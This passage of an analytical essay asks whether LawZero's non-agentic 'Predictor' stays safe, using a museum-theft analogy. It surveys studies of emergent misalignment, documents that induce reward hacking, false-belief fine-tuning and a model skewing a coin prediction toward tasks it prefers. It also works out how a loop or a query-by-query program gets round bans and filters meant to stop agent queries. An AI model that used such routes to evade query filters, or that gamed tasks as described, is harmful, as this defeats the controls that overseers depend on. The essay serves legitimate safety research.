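Some users described GPT-3 as an agent that only wanted to play roles. The essay objects that an agent who wanted to predict text well should try to get text that is easier to predict, and should resist being switched off. Training encourages neither behavior, because the network never generates text during training. This argument is similar to LawZero's argument from consequence invariance.

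Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, have since compared the network to an author in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their example story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. They credit the general idea to several earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. Shanahan's group pointed out that a model need not settle on one character. A chatbot playing twenty questions, for example, may never pick an object. If the user reruns the last step, the chatbot can name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

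The Predictor would return numbers instead of stories, but it would also have to spread its probability over many possible thieves. People who hold the third view can agree with Bengio that the Predictor is not any of these thieves, and with the critics of oracles that its answers contain plans. They add that each plan belongs to a particular kind of agent and comes with that agent's other aims and habits.

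### Which thief?

Suppose that 70% of the thieves people imagine are amateurs, who succeed 2% of the time. Another 25% are professionals, who succeed 20% of the time, and 5% are highly resourced, with money, accomplices and months to prepare, and succeed 80% of the time. The question "What would a thief do?" is then mostly about amateurs.

If "who succeeded" is added to the question, the same calculation as for the door, the skylight and the cupboard changes the mix to 13% amateurs, 48% professionals and 38% highly resourced thieves. The highly resourced thief becomes almost eight times as likely, although nothing in the question is about resources.

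Other traits change too. Suppose that 5% of amateurs, 2% of professionals and 30% of highly resourced thieves would hurt a guard, and that within each group these thieves are as likely to succeed as the rest.

| The question is about | Amateur | Professional | Highly resourced | Would hurt a guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief | 70% | 25% | 5% | 5.5% |
| A thief who succeeded | 13% | 48% | 38% | 13% |
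| A thief who succeeded twice | 1% | 24% | 76% | 23% |
| A thief who brought a thermal lance | 0% | 29% | 71% | 22% |

The last row is based on the assumption that half of the highly resourced thieves, 4% of the professionals and none of the amateurs own a thermal lance (a tool for burning through safes). Mentioning a thief's equipment can therefore change which kind of thief he is likely to be more than saying that he succeeded.

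The person asking can add "and who would never hurt anyone". This removes the violence, but 31% of the successful thieves are still highly resourced, and they may also be more willing to bribe a guard or threaten his family. People can add every aim they think of to the question, but the Predictor still has to infer the rest.

A model's inferences depend on what else it knows. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, imagine telling a model that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knew little about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, but one that knew he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. So a better-informed model can respond to an ordinary-looking question by assuming a much stranger situation.

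They also show how a hint about the author can change an answer. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. The title alone probably suggested an ordinary article, and most ordinary articles with that title would not contain a solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, though it had none. The researchers note that even a serious-looking answer might not be the model's best attempt.

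LawZero's design might reduce a further difficulty with language models. An ordinary model learns from a prompt only that certain words appeared somewhere. "The thief got the coins" could come from a police report or a comic novel, and thieves use different methods in each. Hubinger and colleagues propose marking training text with its date and web address to help a model tell such sources apart. If contextualization works, the Predictor could instead take the sentence as a fact and not consider how a novelist would write about the theft, though it would still have to work out what kind of thief got the coins.

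### More skill than any known thief has shown

A request for extraordinary skill may fit none of the three kinds. A long enough run of successes can make a very rare kind of thief the most likely one, just as it can make a very rare method the most likely one. If one thief in a million belongs to a further kind that never fails, 50 successes in a row raise the probability of that kind to 58%. The question is then mostly about a kind of thief that the model may have seen no examples of.

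Hubinger and colleagues worry that the agent a question calls up will often be an AI. In 1990, the players of an exceptionally strong chess game were most likely human, but by 2022 they were almost certainly machines. As AI systems improve, requests for outstanding work will increasingly call up AI authors, including some that do not yet exist. If a model treats hostile AIs as a likely source of very advanced research, a request for such research could produce its prediction of what a hostile AI would write to manipulate the reader.

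The model wouldn't have to be superintelligent for this to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who sincerely tries to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though he is only human. They also point out that asking a model to predict the future is safe only if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist then. Unless people find a way around this, the method works only if things were going to go well anyway. They mainly propose asking only for what humans would do in settings without advanced AI.

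This danger is much greater for some queries than for others. The question "What would the best possible report on museum security say?" is about a report whose author is unknown, so the Predictor has to guess who wrote it. "If the side door were locked at shift changes, how probable would a theft be?" involves no author, so a hostile AI is relevant only if it might affect thefts at the museum. An agent query falls in between, because it involves an agent but no author. The safest agent seems to be one whom the question defines completely, such as a thief who maximises his expected takings in the two-gallery game. That is his only aim, so he has no hidden ones. Phrases such as "the greatest thief imaginable" are much riskier, because they specify great skill and leave the rest open.

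Even if the Predictor identifies exactly which agent the question is about, it has to infer what someone more skilful than its examples would do. In an early test using chess, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on game transcripts and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its training data. They proved that *low-temperature sampling*, which makes the most likely moves even more likely, can be enough for this.

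Suppose that in some position each weak player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six bad moves, 10% of the time each. A model that copies the players also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of one half, it squares each probability and rescales the results, so the probability of the best move rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model plays the best move every time. As with the forecast about careless thieves, this works only if the mistakes are scattered. In a position where 60% of players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model worse than they are. The method therefore produces a thief who avoids most people's careless errors, but not one who has thought of something new.

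A model can go further by combining what different people did. Suppose one thief enters quietly by the skylight but walks into a motion sensor, while another knows how to avoid the sensors but wakes the guard by forcing the front door. Neither gets the coins. A model that has learned what each step leads to could describe a thief who gets them by using the skylight and then avoiding the sensors. The essay by janus makes this point with the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions for a chosen level of reward. According to janus, it matched the best systems for learning from fixed records, even though it trained on random behaviour. The essay concludes that a model can learn to do better than the best example in its data.

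### Reciting a move or working it out

A model might also answer questions about thieves by repeating what people usually write about them. The two-gallery game shows how such an answer can differ from an ideal thief's plan. Suppose the guard knows the thief's habits and can respond to them. If the thief goes to gallery A with probability p, he can expect 1 − p when the guard watches A and 4p when the guard watches B. These are equal when p is 0.2, and at any other value the guard can hold him to less than 0.8 a night. So the ideal thief goes to the more valuable gallery on only one night in five. Someone repeating common wisdom about thieves and valuables would probably say that he goes there on most nights.

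In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reasoning in a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered textbook games perfectly. They then gave it random payoff tables with no names or stories, in which one player's gain was the other's loss, and asked for both players' strategies. It succeeded in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three, and 2% with five.

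These poor figures still overstate the model's ability, because a game counted as a success if the best of four attempts met a lenient standard. In the two-gallery game, a thief who tossed a coin would have passed if the guard's half of the answer was right. Choosing the option with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72% of the two-option games. When the researchers added three solved examples to the prompt, the model's success rate in those games fell from 34% to 10%, which suggests that it copied the examples' form instead of their method.

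But after Nie and colleagues trained the model on correct solutions to games with two and three options, it solved 61% of games with five, or 33% if only its first attempt counted. Reordering the options or changing the scale of the payoffs barely changed its answers, as should be the case if the model was computing them. It almost always failed at games with twelve options, but it could still solve a three-option game padded to twelve with options that no sensible player would choose. It had apparently learned an approximate method that worked only when few options mattered.

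Larger models do much better. For *GENSTRAT* (2026), Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues wrote a program that invents betting games, and had twelve models play 50 of them in more than 40,000 matches. In one game, each player gets three of eight cards and can peek at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of losing a chip. Later the player who is ahead gets another peek, and at the end players lose three points for every king they hold. Very likely no one has published advice on this game. The researchers computed perfect play for 27 of the games. The leading models did as well against it as a perfect player would have, and weaker models lost to it. Over all 50 games, the strongest model, gpt-6-astra, averaged about 3.3 chips per game more than the weakest, llama-3.3-70b. On the eight hardest games, the gap between best and worst was 5.6 chips.

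Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge that new games rule out memorised solutions but not general knowledge of how to bluff or bet. That is hardly an objection here, since a human expert would use the same knowledge. The results are much better evidence than earlier tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argued from such tournaments that models reason, partly because the models had distinct styles and gave sensible explanations for their moves, but they could have learned both from the enormous literature on that game.

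Playing a game perfectly differs from predicting a particular player. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested whether models could adapt to opponents who think a fixed number of steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent at all, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below.

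In familiar games, a player's move often doesn't show the player's level. Suppose a level-0 thief goes to gallery A because it is worth more. A level-1 guard watches A, a level-2 thief goes to B, a level-3 guard watches B, and a level-4 thief goes back to A. Someone who sees a thief in A can't tell whether the thief has thought about the guard a great deal or not at all. Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed games in which each level leads to a different move. In one, five players sit in a ring and each names a number up to 20. A player earns a large bonus for naming exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a small one for naming exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. If level 0 names 20, the next levels name 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that only subtracted 3 each time would be wrong at level 4.

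Four models played against opponents from level 0 to level 9. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models were accurate even at high levels. When they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, though more in some games than in others. Their mistakes came from reasoning the wrong number of steps; they correctly worked out the best reply to the move they expected. Shadarevian and colleagues found something similar in their betting games, where showing a model its opponent's strategy improved its result by about 0.7 chips per game.

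So current models seem better at predicting what a well-described agent would do than at identifying which agent they are dealing with. This supports the third view's emphasis on the choice of agent. It also means that a wrong answer can have two causes. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted an ignorant character or may not have known any better. Similarly, a model that predicts a thief will force the front door may be predicting what an amateur would do, or it may have failed to find the plan that uses the cupboard. The museum therefore can't treat that answer as evidence that a better thief would have no better plan.

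An oracle can tell burglars more than they could already read if it works things out instead of only reciting what people have written about thieves. It can then apply general methods to a building that no book describes, which makes it more useful to both the head of security and a burglar.

### Agents need world models, but do world models need agents?

There is also a mathematical reason why reciting can't be enough for a system that is good at many tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of up to n steps. They assume that it can see everything relevant about its surroundings, and that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the probability that a perfect agent would. They prove that its choices then determine a model of how the surroundings work. If an action leads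 to some result with probability P, one can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and less than 1 percentage point for goals of 10,001 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between goals. Suppose a thief knows how often a skylight's latch gives way. We ask him to try it 100 times and to aim for either at most 30 openings or more than 30. If the latch opens about half the time, a competent thief chooses "more than 30". As we raise the threshold, he switches to the other goal at around 50, and the switching point reveals how often the latch opens, even if he can't put it into words.

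Suppose the Predictor could say what a competent thief would do at every point in the museum, for a wide range of long goals. Anyone who followed its answers would be an agent of the kind the theorem covers, so the answers must contain an accurate model of the museum. The Predictor could not produce them from familiar remarks about thieves alone. A second theorem shows that the goals must be long, because an agent who cares only about the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

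Richens and colleagues do not prove the converse, that anything that contains a world model is an agent. The climate model that Bengio compared the Predictor to is a counterexample. They also say their theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not how the agent uses it.

They compare their theorem with two older problems. Planning works out an agent's actions from its goals and how the world works. One can also try to infer an agent's goals from its actions and how the world works. Their theorem covers the remaining case, in which the goals and actions reveal how the world works. A world model is only one of these three parts, so it can't determine a course of action without a goal. If the question doesn't supply one, as in "what would the person on this camera do next?", the Predictor has to infer it from behaviour, and different goals may fit the same behaviour.

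### Does a model that acts still predict neutrally?

The simulator view fits best when a model has been trained only to predict text. Developers usually go on to train it to be a helpful assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared several models before and after such training. The assistants were worse at predicting websites, encyclopedia articles, news stories and even conversations with assistants. They still did worse after both versions were trained further on the kind of text in the test.

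Li and colleagues also found that the assistants often repeated the same phrases across answers. They collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and on average the most common run of ten words or word fragments appeared in 60 of the 100. They suggest that an agent must be able to predict its own later behaviour to carry out a long task, so it keeps to a few predictable paths. A predictor of other people has to allow for everything they might do. An assistant asked about thieves might therefore describe a narrower range of them than exists. These were early models, and the experiments don't show that the trade-off between acting and predicting is unavoidable.

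A more recent test by Marks and colleagues found that a preference affected a prediction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the assistant would get a probability puzzle, a kind of task it tends to prefer, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The model that developers had trained into the assistant usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

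The coin has no goals, so this can't be an accurate portrayal of some character's wishes. The original model gave roughly even odds on the same messages, so the later model probably wasn't treating them as part of a story, in which coins often land conveniently. The later training evidently made the assistant's preferences affect text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of where such preferences might lie. In one, the network is like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. In the opposite view, the network has its own goals and plays the characters to achieve them. An intermediate view is that training might produce a simple mechanism that selects characters. For example, if developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping people talking, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The conversations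 would then serve a goal that none of the characters had. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence so far settles which view is right.

On the third view, a mechanism that selects characters would be especially troubling, because something other than a question's wording could affect which thief it calls up. Even a careful question could then get a thief chosen for his effect on the reader. LawZero's training is meant to prevent this by never rewarding the Predictor for such effects. The original model's even odds are mildly encouraging, because that model was also trained mainly to predict.

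The results are less encouraging for Bengio's plan to use a single network as both an agent's guardrail and its policy. Li and colleagues suggest that systems that have to predict and act might do better to combine separate models for the two jobs. Bengio proposed sharing one network to stop the policy from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes. But if training the policy also made the network a less neutral predictor, the guardrail's estimates of harm could become biased in favor of the actions the policy tends to select.

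## Whether agents that are only supposed shape the model that reads about them

So far, the supposed agent has come from the question. But before anyone asked it a question, the Predictor would have read about many supposed agents, such as the attackers in security manuals and the treacherous machines in essays about AI safety. If reading about them changed the Predictor, its answers could be biased even when the question introduced no agent.

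The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* argues that publicly describing how an AI might go wrong could make AI systems more likely to go wrong that way. The opposite view is that a model can learn what "suppose" means. The museum's staff can read "Suppose a thief knows the guards' timetable" without concluding that a thief has the timetable or wanting to steal anything, and perhaps a model can too. LawZero needs something like this to be true, because contextualization would only mark the memo as something the head of security wrote.

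The memo could affect a model in three ways. The model might *believe the claim* and tell people that a thief has the timetable. It might *imitate the agent* and leave the side door open at shift changes if the museum let it run the locks. Or it might *predict the agent better* and give more accurate answers about when a thief with a timetable would come. Only the first two are faults, since the Predictor is trained to predict better.

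### Stories about AIs that misbehave

The forum post responded to an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set described Claude as often *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, and the other described Claude as never doing so. Both sets used the relevant terms about equally often, and neither contained an example of the behaviour.

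The researchers trained several models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The XL model cheated 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after reading about the Claude that cheats, and 3.5% after reading about the Claude that doesn't. The documents about cheating caused no increase in a model called L, and the researchers don't know why. Realistic further training as an assistant removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program, and left only weak traces of the milder ones.

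These documents presented Claude's habits as fact rather than supposition, and the models then had to write an assistant's replies. A model that continues text does this by predicting what the assistant would write, so what it has learned about AI assistants can directly affect how it behaves. A text about thieves has no such direct effect unless somebody asks the model to play a thief.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in models they trained from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion words or word fragments. For two of the models, about 1% of their training text consisted of millions of generated documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. They included science fiction and text in the style of news articles or research papers. The researchers then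 told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

| What the model read | Bad choices in scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

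The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and none outside the scenarios they covered. After every model had received the same further training as an assistant, the one trained on these documents even made fewer bad choices than the one trained only on web text. This is weak support for keeping threat models private. The second row supports it somewhat better, but few writers could come close to removing most discussion of AI from the web. Adding accounts of good behaviour worked much better than removing accounts of bad behaviour.

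Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. Imitation and prediction can't be separated in this setting, because a model that expects assistants to resist being switched off will choose to resist when it plays one. The test also doesn't show whether the predictions got better, which would require a comparison with what real assistants do. A system that had recorded the generated documents only as stories should hardly have changed its forecast for real assistants.

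### Insecure code for a good reason

Another group of experiments kept the bad behaviour the same and changed only the reason for it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* language models, meaning they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples, in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The resulting models also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same code, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that this was because an assistant that gives a teacher the insecure code she asked for need not have bad intentions.

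Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the control with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Almost none of the answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 7.1% were when the same questions were wrapped in a request that mentioned a class and legitimate purposes. Asked about gender roles, for example, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. The result did not clearly carry over to GPT-4o, where the rate with the class wording was 0.3%.

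So the good reason did not always prevent the models from learning the bad behaviour. In GPT-4.1, it partly confined the behaviour to situations that resembled the training. A museum that trained an assistant on security drills in which it played the thief might similarly find that the assistant behaved well except when someone mentioned a drill.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never spoke Spanish without the instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. The instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change how it spoke in general. A request for insecure code may work in the same way. For the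 code, Tan and colleagues also tried different instructions. Only those that described the unwanted behaviour helped, and a similarly worded one that just said users often ask for code did not.

The meaning of a frame therefore matters during training, but what later triggers the behaviour can be little more than the frame's wording. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal details that together fit Adolf Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when they received the instruction, and rarely or never did without it. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different instruction produced a model that responded only to very similar wordings. Still, a model that had properly learned what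 the frame meant should not adopt the character when told not to.

### Labels that say a text is false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured belief, whereas these experiments measured conduct. The researchers generated tens of thousands of documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.3 70B on those documents. They consider a belief deeper the more the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements. By these measures, the model often came to believe the claims, except for some that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity.

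The researchers then put a label at the top of every document saying that someone had made it up to teach language models something false. In another version, the label also listed which parts were false. Both labels reduced belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The model could interpret the labels, since it readily answered that the documents were false when asked about them.

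The researchers did prevent the model from believing the claims when they replaced the documents with chats. Each chat began with an instruction that listed the claims, labeled them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the instruction was removed, the model answered truthfully. Labeling the claims false in the chats without telling the model to pretend was not enough to prevent belief, and the full instruction was less effective when placed above documents. Slocum and colleagues think the training affected the role-playing part of the model rather than its ordinary beliefs.

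When a model ignores a label that it understands, a likely reason is that using the label would barely improve its predictions. Suppose a model reads 1,000 documents labelled as false, all of which say that the museum's side door sticks. It can predict them equally well by learning "the side door sticks" or "documents with this label say that the side door sticks". Now add 100 inspection reports without the label, which say that the door opens freely. A model that ignores the label can do no better than give "sticks" a probability of 1,000/1,100 in every document, which adds about 480 bits to its total loss over the whole set. Training favours using the label only once these reports are included.

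An experiment with thousands of false claims fits this explanation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 claims. Each document followed a tag stating the claim it was based on. They also included true claims, and ordinary requests with an empty tag or no tag. The text changed with the claim in the tag, so the tag was useful for predicting the text.

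They then put new false claims in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model answered as if the claim were true, without mentioning the tag, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, which models trained in the usual way on a single false claim tended to lose. So a network can learn a marker that works much like "suppose", even for suppositions that were not in its training data. However, it was more likely to give up the claim when a user objected than a model trained on that claim alone.

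Other markers may work for less interesting reasons. An informal test in *gabeorosan's shortform* found that a plain denial had little effect on whether a model believed a document, but adding a fiction author's name or an expert's rebuttal made the model less likely to believe it. A reader objected that because the test used only one claim, the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim. gabeorosan agreed that this and differences in phrasing largely explained the result.

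### Asserting what one doesn't believe

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a problem with an approach that might seem safest, in which a model keeps its true beliefs while it learns to talk as if a supposition were true. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of twelve recent events, using two sets of examples for each event. For one set, they told a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version was true and what had followed from it.

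Both sets taught the model to assert the same falsehood, but for 11 of the 12 events, the set based on a coherent world caused less misalignment on unrelated questions. It also left the model believing the true version less. Among models trained on the bare assertions, those that still represented the truth most strongly were the most misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between what the model says and what it believes causes the misalignment. Filters for harmful content flagged almost nothing in either set.

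This result seems to conflict with the success of the instruction to pretend, but Llama's training examples included that instruction, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed theirs before training. Their model was trained on an assistant that said false things for no stated reason, much like the assistant that wrote insecure code without being asked. The experiment is therefore a good test of how unexplained falsehoods affect a model, but not of whether a model can use a visible "suppose". Nobody seems to have checked whether training Llama to pretend affected its behavior elsewhere.

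### What carries over to the Predictor

The results on belief are the most worrying for LawZero. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to use the same representation for a sentence whether it is stated as fact or as somebody's claim, because this is the most compact way to store it. They need this, since otherwise evidence about real robberies could not bear on whether the memo's claims are true. But it also means that training on claims could change what the Predictor believes. Thousands of records of consultants saying that a thief would come at the shift change would all train the same representation of "a thief would come at the shift change". Marking the records correctly is not enough, because Llama's example shows that a network can recognise a label and still absorb what the label warns about.

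The Predictor's training would provide more of the contrast that makes a marker worth using, because the Predictor would have to assign separate probabilities to "the head of security wrote that the side door sticks" and "the side door sticks". Inspection reports would be direct evidence about the second statement. This should work well for doors but less well for supposed agents, because few records show what a perfectly rational thief does.

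The conflict between saying and believing is less of a concern. The Predictor can predict a false statement without asserting it, as with the guard's report about the camera, and its training never requires it to assert something it rates as false. This is an advantage over training an assistant to play along, although this argument rests on the design, not on measurements.

The Predictor has no role to imitate when it judges statements, but a scaffold could give it one by asking what a helpful AI assistant would do next and then acting on the answer. Stories about AI assistants could then affect the scaffold's conduct, much as Tice and colleagues found, even if every answer was an honest forecast. A scaffold that used consequence queries would avoid this influence, because the answer to "what would happen if the side door were left open?" doesn't depend on what assistants are like.

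There is much less evidence about whether the model's predictions improve, because these experiments didn't compare its forecasts with what the agents would really do. The closest evidence is that Nie and colleagues' small model got much better at larger games after training on correct solutions. LawZero wants this effect, but Nie and colleagues didn't test whether the training changed the model's beliefs or conduct elsewhere.

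### Texts that differ in a single word

The gap could be closed with *minimal pairs*, which are training texts that are identical except for how they mark the supposition. Researchers could invent several thousand museums and write one sentence about each:

| Marking | Sentence | Effect on the probability that a thief has the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | A thief knows the guards' timetable. | Should rise if the writer is reliable |
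| Supposed | Suppose a thief knows the guards' timetable. | Should stay the same |
| Denied | No thief knows the guards' timetable. | Should fall if the writer is reliable |
| Fictional | In the novel, a thief knows the guards' timetable. | Should stay the same |

A program should choose at random which museums get which marking. A real leak can prompt someone to write "suppose", so the program should also decide at random whether a thief really has the timetable at each "supposed" or "fictional" museum. Any change in the model's belief would then be a mistake.

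Testing more museums gives a more precise estimate. If a model believes the claim for about 10% of the museums with a given marking, the standard error of that figure is about 9 percentage points with 12 museums and 1 point with 1,000. A large set also prevents the model from passing by learning to disbelieve one particular claim. Some test items should use markings that never appeared in training, such as "imagine that" or "say there were", to check that the model has learned more than a few fixed phrases.

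The researchers would need three measurements to separate the three effects. They would measure belief by asking the model how probable it is that a thief has the timetable. They would measure prediction by asking when a thief with the timetable would come, using new museums where a program can calculate the right answer. They would measure imitation by putting the model in a scaffold that runs the museum's locks and checking whether it starts leaving doors open. They should repeat this last test with requests that resemble the training texts, because GPT-4.1 looked harmless when tested without such requests.

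An experiment should use the same texts to train models that continue text and models that judge contextualized statements, starting each kind both from scratch and from an existing language model. If only the models that continue text treated suppositions as assertions, the difference would be due to the objective or the contextualized records. If both kinds did so when trained from an existing model but not when trained from scratch, that would be good evidence for LawZero's decision not to start from an existing model. If the judging model trained from scratch also treated suppositions as assertions, contextualization would have failed at its intended task, even with every record marked correctly.

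## Whether refusing or filtering questions about agents would help

A Predictor that had learned exactly what "suppose" means would still answer a burglar's questions about supposed thieves. LawZero has proposed both refusing such questions and having the Predictor estimate which answers are too dangerous to release.

### How a loop turns answers into an agent

The loop that Bengio and colleagues warned about in 2025 turns the Scientist AI into an agent by asking what an agent would do and then doing it. For the museum's coins, the code might go like this:

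1. List ten things the burglar could do next.
2. Ask how probable it is that a thief who gets the coins would do each of them, given the context.
3. Tell the burglar to do the most probable one.
4. Add that action, and whatever the burglar then saw, to the context and start again.

Bengio and colleagues count the Predictor's lack of memory as a protection, because an agent usually keeps a lasting record of its goals and situation. In the loop, the context serves as that record, and after three rounds it might read "wants the coins, has a copied pass, is in the café kitchen, guard has just gone upstairs".

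They also saw a danger in asking for a plan all at once. Picking the most probable plans can resemble maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the rules, the most likely plans may be those that exploit a gap in the rules. For example, a curator who asks how a manager would halve the museum's reported thefts at no cost may get a plan to report fewer thefts.

They proposed the guardrail as a remedy, but stressed that it would not be enough without laws, regulation and treaties.

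### A ban for the public

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed two stricter rules for public users and were optimistic that these might suffice. Users could ask only in "fact mode", the wording that contextualized data reserves for facts, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The question about how Albert Hofmann would make LSD breaks the second rule, even if it begins with "factually". Another copy of the Scientist AI would filter out such questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

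Fact mode prevents a program from recovering a burglar's written plan word by word, because it blocks questions about what somebody would write. The rule about agents stops the loop in the form above, because its second step is a question about what a thief would do.

The rule would also protect honest users from some mistakes. The answer to a question about a brilliant strategist can reflect aims that the user didn't ask for, and the answer to a question about how people succeeded can recommend a method that worked by luck. Requiring users to ask what an action would lead to avoids both problems. The rule would be less effective at stopping a determined burglar.

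### How many questions a burglar would need

Suppose the theft takes eight steps, with ten options at each. Using the loop, the burglar asks about ten options eight times, which takes 80 probabilities. Under the ban, the burglar can switch to consequence queries, such as "if these eight things happened in this order, how probable is it that the coins would be gone by morning?" There are 10^8 possible plans, so scoring them all takes 100 million probabilities.

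The burglar could save effort by scoring unfinished plans, but the Predictor can't predict what would follow from copying a staff pass without assuming something about the other seven steps. Suppose an ordinary thief who started with the pass would get the coins 10% of the time, and an expert 90% of the time. Starting from the roof, the ordinary thief would succeed 20% of the time and the expert 30%. The pass is the better start only for someone who will carry on like an expert, so a question about an unfinished plan still involves a supposed agent. The burglar can name the expert, which the ban forbids, or let the Predictor assume an ordinary thief.

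The ordinary thief is still some use to him. At each step, the best option scores at least as well as the average of the options ordinary thieves choose, so the plan never gets worse as the program fills it in. Here the program would start from the roof and end with a plan that works 20% to 30% of the time.

A more patient burglar can get the expert's plan without mentioning any agent. Suppose that only his position matters at each step, and that there are ten possible positions. For the last step, his program requests the probability that each of the ten options succeeds from each position, which takes 100 probabilities. For each of the six steps before that, it requests the probability that each option leads from each position to each of the next ten, which takes 1,000. The first step has only one starting position, so it takes another 100. With these 6,200 numbers, the program can work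 backwards to find the best option from every position at every step. The burglar's own code then does the expert's planning, so a filter on questions can't detect it.

| Method | Probabilities needed | Time at 1,000 a day | Who chooses the later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 80 | 2 hours | A successful thief, named in the question |
| Scoring unfinished plans | 80 | 2 hours | An ordinary thief, whom the question leaves out |
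| Working backwards through ten positions | 6,200 | 6 days | The burglar's program |
| Scoring every whole plan | 100 million | 274 years | Nobody, because each plan is complete |

The ban therefore makes plans take longer to find but doesn't prevent anyone from finding them. The delay depends on the building and on the limit on queries. If 100 different situations could matter at each stage, working backwards would take about 602,000 probabilities, or 20 months at 1,000 a day. Without a daily limit, a program that asked 1,000 questions a second could score all 100 million plans in 28 hours. But LawZero wants scientists to use the system to compare large numbers of hypotheses and experiments, and a limit of 1,000 questions a day would severely restrict that work.

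In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a narrower filter, in which the guardrail could reject any question whose premise is impossible or extremely improbable, especially if harm could result. This would block questions about a thief who has committed 88 perfect burglaries, but allow questions about one who knows the timetable. It wouldn't reliably stop the loop, because the program picks probable steps. If each of the first seven steps had a probability of one half, the context would still describe one successful thief in 128, which the filter might not treat as extremely improbable.

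### What the museum would lose

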